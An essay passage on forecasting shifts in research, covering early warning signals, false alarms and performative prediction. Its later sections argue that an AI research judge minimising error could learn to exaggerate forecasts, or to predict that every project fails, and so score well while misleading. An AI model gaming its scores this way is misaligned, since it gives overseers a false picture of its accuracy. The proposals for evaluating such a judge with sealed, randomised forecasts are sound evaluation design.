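Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this mistake to a famous one in court. A mathematics instructor had calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description of the culprit. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, but the California Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. A tiny chance that any one innocent person matches doesn't mean that a person who matches is almost certainly guilty. At 1 in 12 million, about two people in a population of 24 million would match by chance.

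### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Boettiger and Hastings wrote about warnings of tipping points, thresholds at which a small change in conditions sends a system into a very different state. For example, a clear lake may suddenly turn murky after years of slowly increasing pollution. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a threshold, an effect called critical slowing down.

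Their simplest model is

next deviation = a × current deviation + σ × random shock

The deviation is the system's distance from its normal level, a is the share of that distance that remains after one period, and σ is the typical size of the shocks. If a is 0.5, a deviation of 10 takes four periods to shrink below 1. If a is 0.9, it takes 22 periods.

When recovery is slow, new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded, so the deviations build up. The variance settles at the value V for which V = a²V + σ², which gives

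V = σ² / (1 − a²)

With σ equal to 1, the variance rises from 1.33 when a is 0.5 to 5.26 when a is 0.9, almost quadrupling although the shocks are no larger. Successive values also become more alike (rising autocorrelation). A forecaster could in principle see both signs without knowing what is pushing the system toward the threshold.

Research might behave like this if a method's popularity sustains itself. People who use a method write software for it and train students in it, which gives others a reason to use it too. An impressive result from a rival method would draw some users away, and they would take longer to come back if the old method were losing its appeal. The variance in the old method's share of papers might then rise before the field switched. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues proposed looking for rising variance in research papers but had not yet tested the idea.

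### Tests on lakes and markets

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) tested the theory on a whole lake. Over three years, researchers gradually added top predators to destabilise its food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the transition was complete. The food web was already reorganising when they appeared, so they may have been early detection rather than foresight.

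Boettiger and Hastings showed how studying past collapses can make the signs look more reliable than they are. They simulated a population that normally stays near a stable size but dies out if it falls below a threshold. Conditions never changed, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but in 266 runs it collapsed by chance. In many of these runs, variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse, more than in the runs as a whole. A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick series of losses, which looks like slow recovery.

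At the time of the warnings, each of these populations still had a strong tendency to recover and was unlikely to collapse, so the later collapses don't show that the warnings were right. Similarly, someone who studied only research fields that had changed abruptly could find turbulent years before each change, even one that came from a single lucky result.

Experiments with many copies of the same system avoid this bias, because researchers can also count the copies that don't collapse. In their companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. When they set the variance signal to catch 90% of approaching transitions in a simulation, it also gave false alarms in 49% of the cases where no transition was approaching. If a signal were equally accurate for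 research topics with a base rate of 13.5%, about 22% of its alarms would be right, a smaller share than with Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria.

O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signs on plankton from nine lakes, using 44 series of measurements that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. A machine-learning model flagged 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also flagged 80% of the other series. If those rates held for all 286 series, about 17% of its alarms would be right, when 15% of the series led up to a tipping point. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, lowering the probability of a transition to about 7%. O’Brien and colleagues see some merit in the model where missing a transition does more harm than intervening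 needlessly, as the action rule also implies.

The evidence from financial markets is also mixed. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of stock market crashes, found no slowing down before crashes, but prices did become more variable before every known one. Variability also rose strongly seven times when no crash followed.

### Why research may give no such warning

Critical slowing down requires a gradual approach to a threshold. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, note that it may not occur if a transition comes from chance, from conditions that change too fast, or from a sudden outside shock. The chips in the laboratory example are an outside shock, so B's lead over A would have fluctuated as usual until the day the price fell, and even careful measurement of its variance would have given the judge no warning.

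Gradual changes can also happen without warning signs. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found simple ecological models in which the usual signs don't appear before a collapse. In other models, recovery gets faster and variance falls before a transition. Conversely, in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identified classes of systems that always show the signs but never have such a transition. Nobody has established which of these models research fields resemble.

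There are also few data points. Khanbayov and Kurban had nine yearly counts for each topic, but Scheffer and colleagues caution that detecting a rise in autocorrelation may take a long time series. The number of AI papers grew eightfold over those nine years, and a strong trend like that can produce a false signal by itself.

Scheffer and colleagues also describe a more active approach, disturbing a small part of a system to see how quickly it recovers. Similarly, a research laboratory could, for example, charge one small team a fifth of the normal price for computing and see whether the team switches to B. This would show what a price fall would do, but not whether one was coming.

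### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a reliable sign may stop working once people use it. According to Scheffer and colleagues, financial traders who discover a predictable pattern profit from it until it disappears. German households similarly altered the effects of the 2007 tax rise by buying cars early.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A warning of a crisis can instead turn out wrong because it leads people to prevent the crisis, as with the brake repair that Castle and colleagues describe.

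A forecast that B will pay off can attract people to B. Their work can improve B and help make the forecast true, but it can also make the forecast false if they compete for the same few discoveries.

Suppose a new direction offers 100 easy results in its first year, divided equally among the laboratories that enter. For each result per laboratory that a trusted judge forecasts, four laboratories enter. If the judge forecasts ten, 40 laboratories enter and get 2.5 each. If the judge then uses that result to forecast 2.5 for the next such direction, only ten enter and they get ten each. The judge could alternate between these two forecasts forever and be wrong every time. Only a forecast of five comes true, because it attracts 20 laboratories, which get five each.

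In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from such reactions that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that three later scholars replied that some forecast must match the outcome it produces, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The forecast of five results is an example. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a forecaster can find such a forecast by repeatedly retraining on new outcomes, but only under certain conditions. One condition, which the crowding example violates, is that the outcomes don't react too strongly to the forecasts.

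### When the judge also does the research

A judge that also carries out the research has more influence over its own record. If an AI system that designs its own experiments, like the models in Sherburn's *TasteVal*, always chooses A, it will collect plenty of results from A and none from B. Retraining on those results will not correct its low rating of B, even if its forecasts for A are excellent.

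Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using the first model. The judge that always chooses A can meet this standard and still be wrong about B. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is measured on the data it would itself produce.

Even the optimal model may not forecast honestly, as their example of a biased coin shows when applied to research. Suppose 60% of promising proposals would succeed if the judge gave them a neutral forecast of 50%, and each percentage point above 50% attracts money that raises the true chance of success by 0.3 points. A forecast of 60% is then too low, because 63% succeed, while a forecast of 64.3% matches the success rate. But a forecast of 75% has a smaller mean squared error than the accurate forecast, 0.225 instead of 0.230, although only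 67.5% of the proposals succeed. The extra money makes success more certain, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A judge trained only to reduce its error could therefore learn to exaggerate.

Calibration, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, is not enough either. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always be well calibrated, however people react. But the forecasts can be useless. In one example, the true chance of success is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but can't tell successes from failures.

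In the same example, only 1% of the projects succeed when the forecast is zero, so that forecast has almost the smallest possible error. A research judge with that much influence could get a nearly perfect score by predicting that every project will fail.

### Scoring a judge fairly

Separating a judge's foresight from its influence requires knowing what happens when nobody acts on its forecasts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes outcomes with a prediction system in use from outcomes without it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) similarly treats using a predictive model as an intervention, which suggests testing the model much as doctors test a drug.

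A funding agency could ask the judge for each of 100 proposals' probability of success, publish a random half of the forecasts to the people who allocate money and staff, and seal the other half until the results are in. Suppose the judge gives every proposal a 60% chance. If 30 of the 50 proposals with sealed forecasts succeed, and 40 of the 50 with published forecasts do, the judge was right about what would happen without its influence, and publication raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. If the agency didn't separate the two halves, it would see 70 successes in 100 and conclude that the judge was too cautious.

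This comparison fails if publishing some forecasts diverts money from proposals whose forecasts are sealed. The agency could reduce the problem by publishing all the forecasts in some subfields and sealing all of them in others, but it would then need many subfields to get a clear result.

The agency also needs results from ideas the judge rejects. It could fund a small random share of them, so the judge's mistakes about B would show up in the record. In the laboratory example, the pilot team does this for two results a quarter.

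Where crowding matters, the judge can make its forecasts conditional on how many laboratories enter, for example ten results each if ten enter and 2.5 each if 40 do. The agency would score only the forecast for the number that entered. It could treat warnings the same way. If the judge forecasts that B will overtake A once the price of computing more than halves, and the price never falls that far, the agency should count the forecast as neither a success nor a false alarm.
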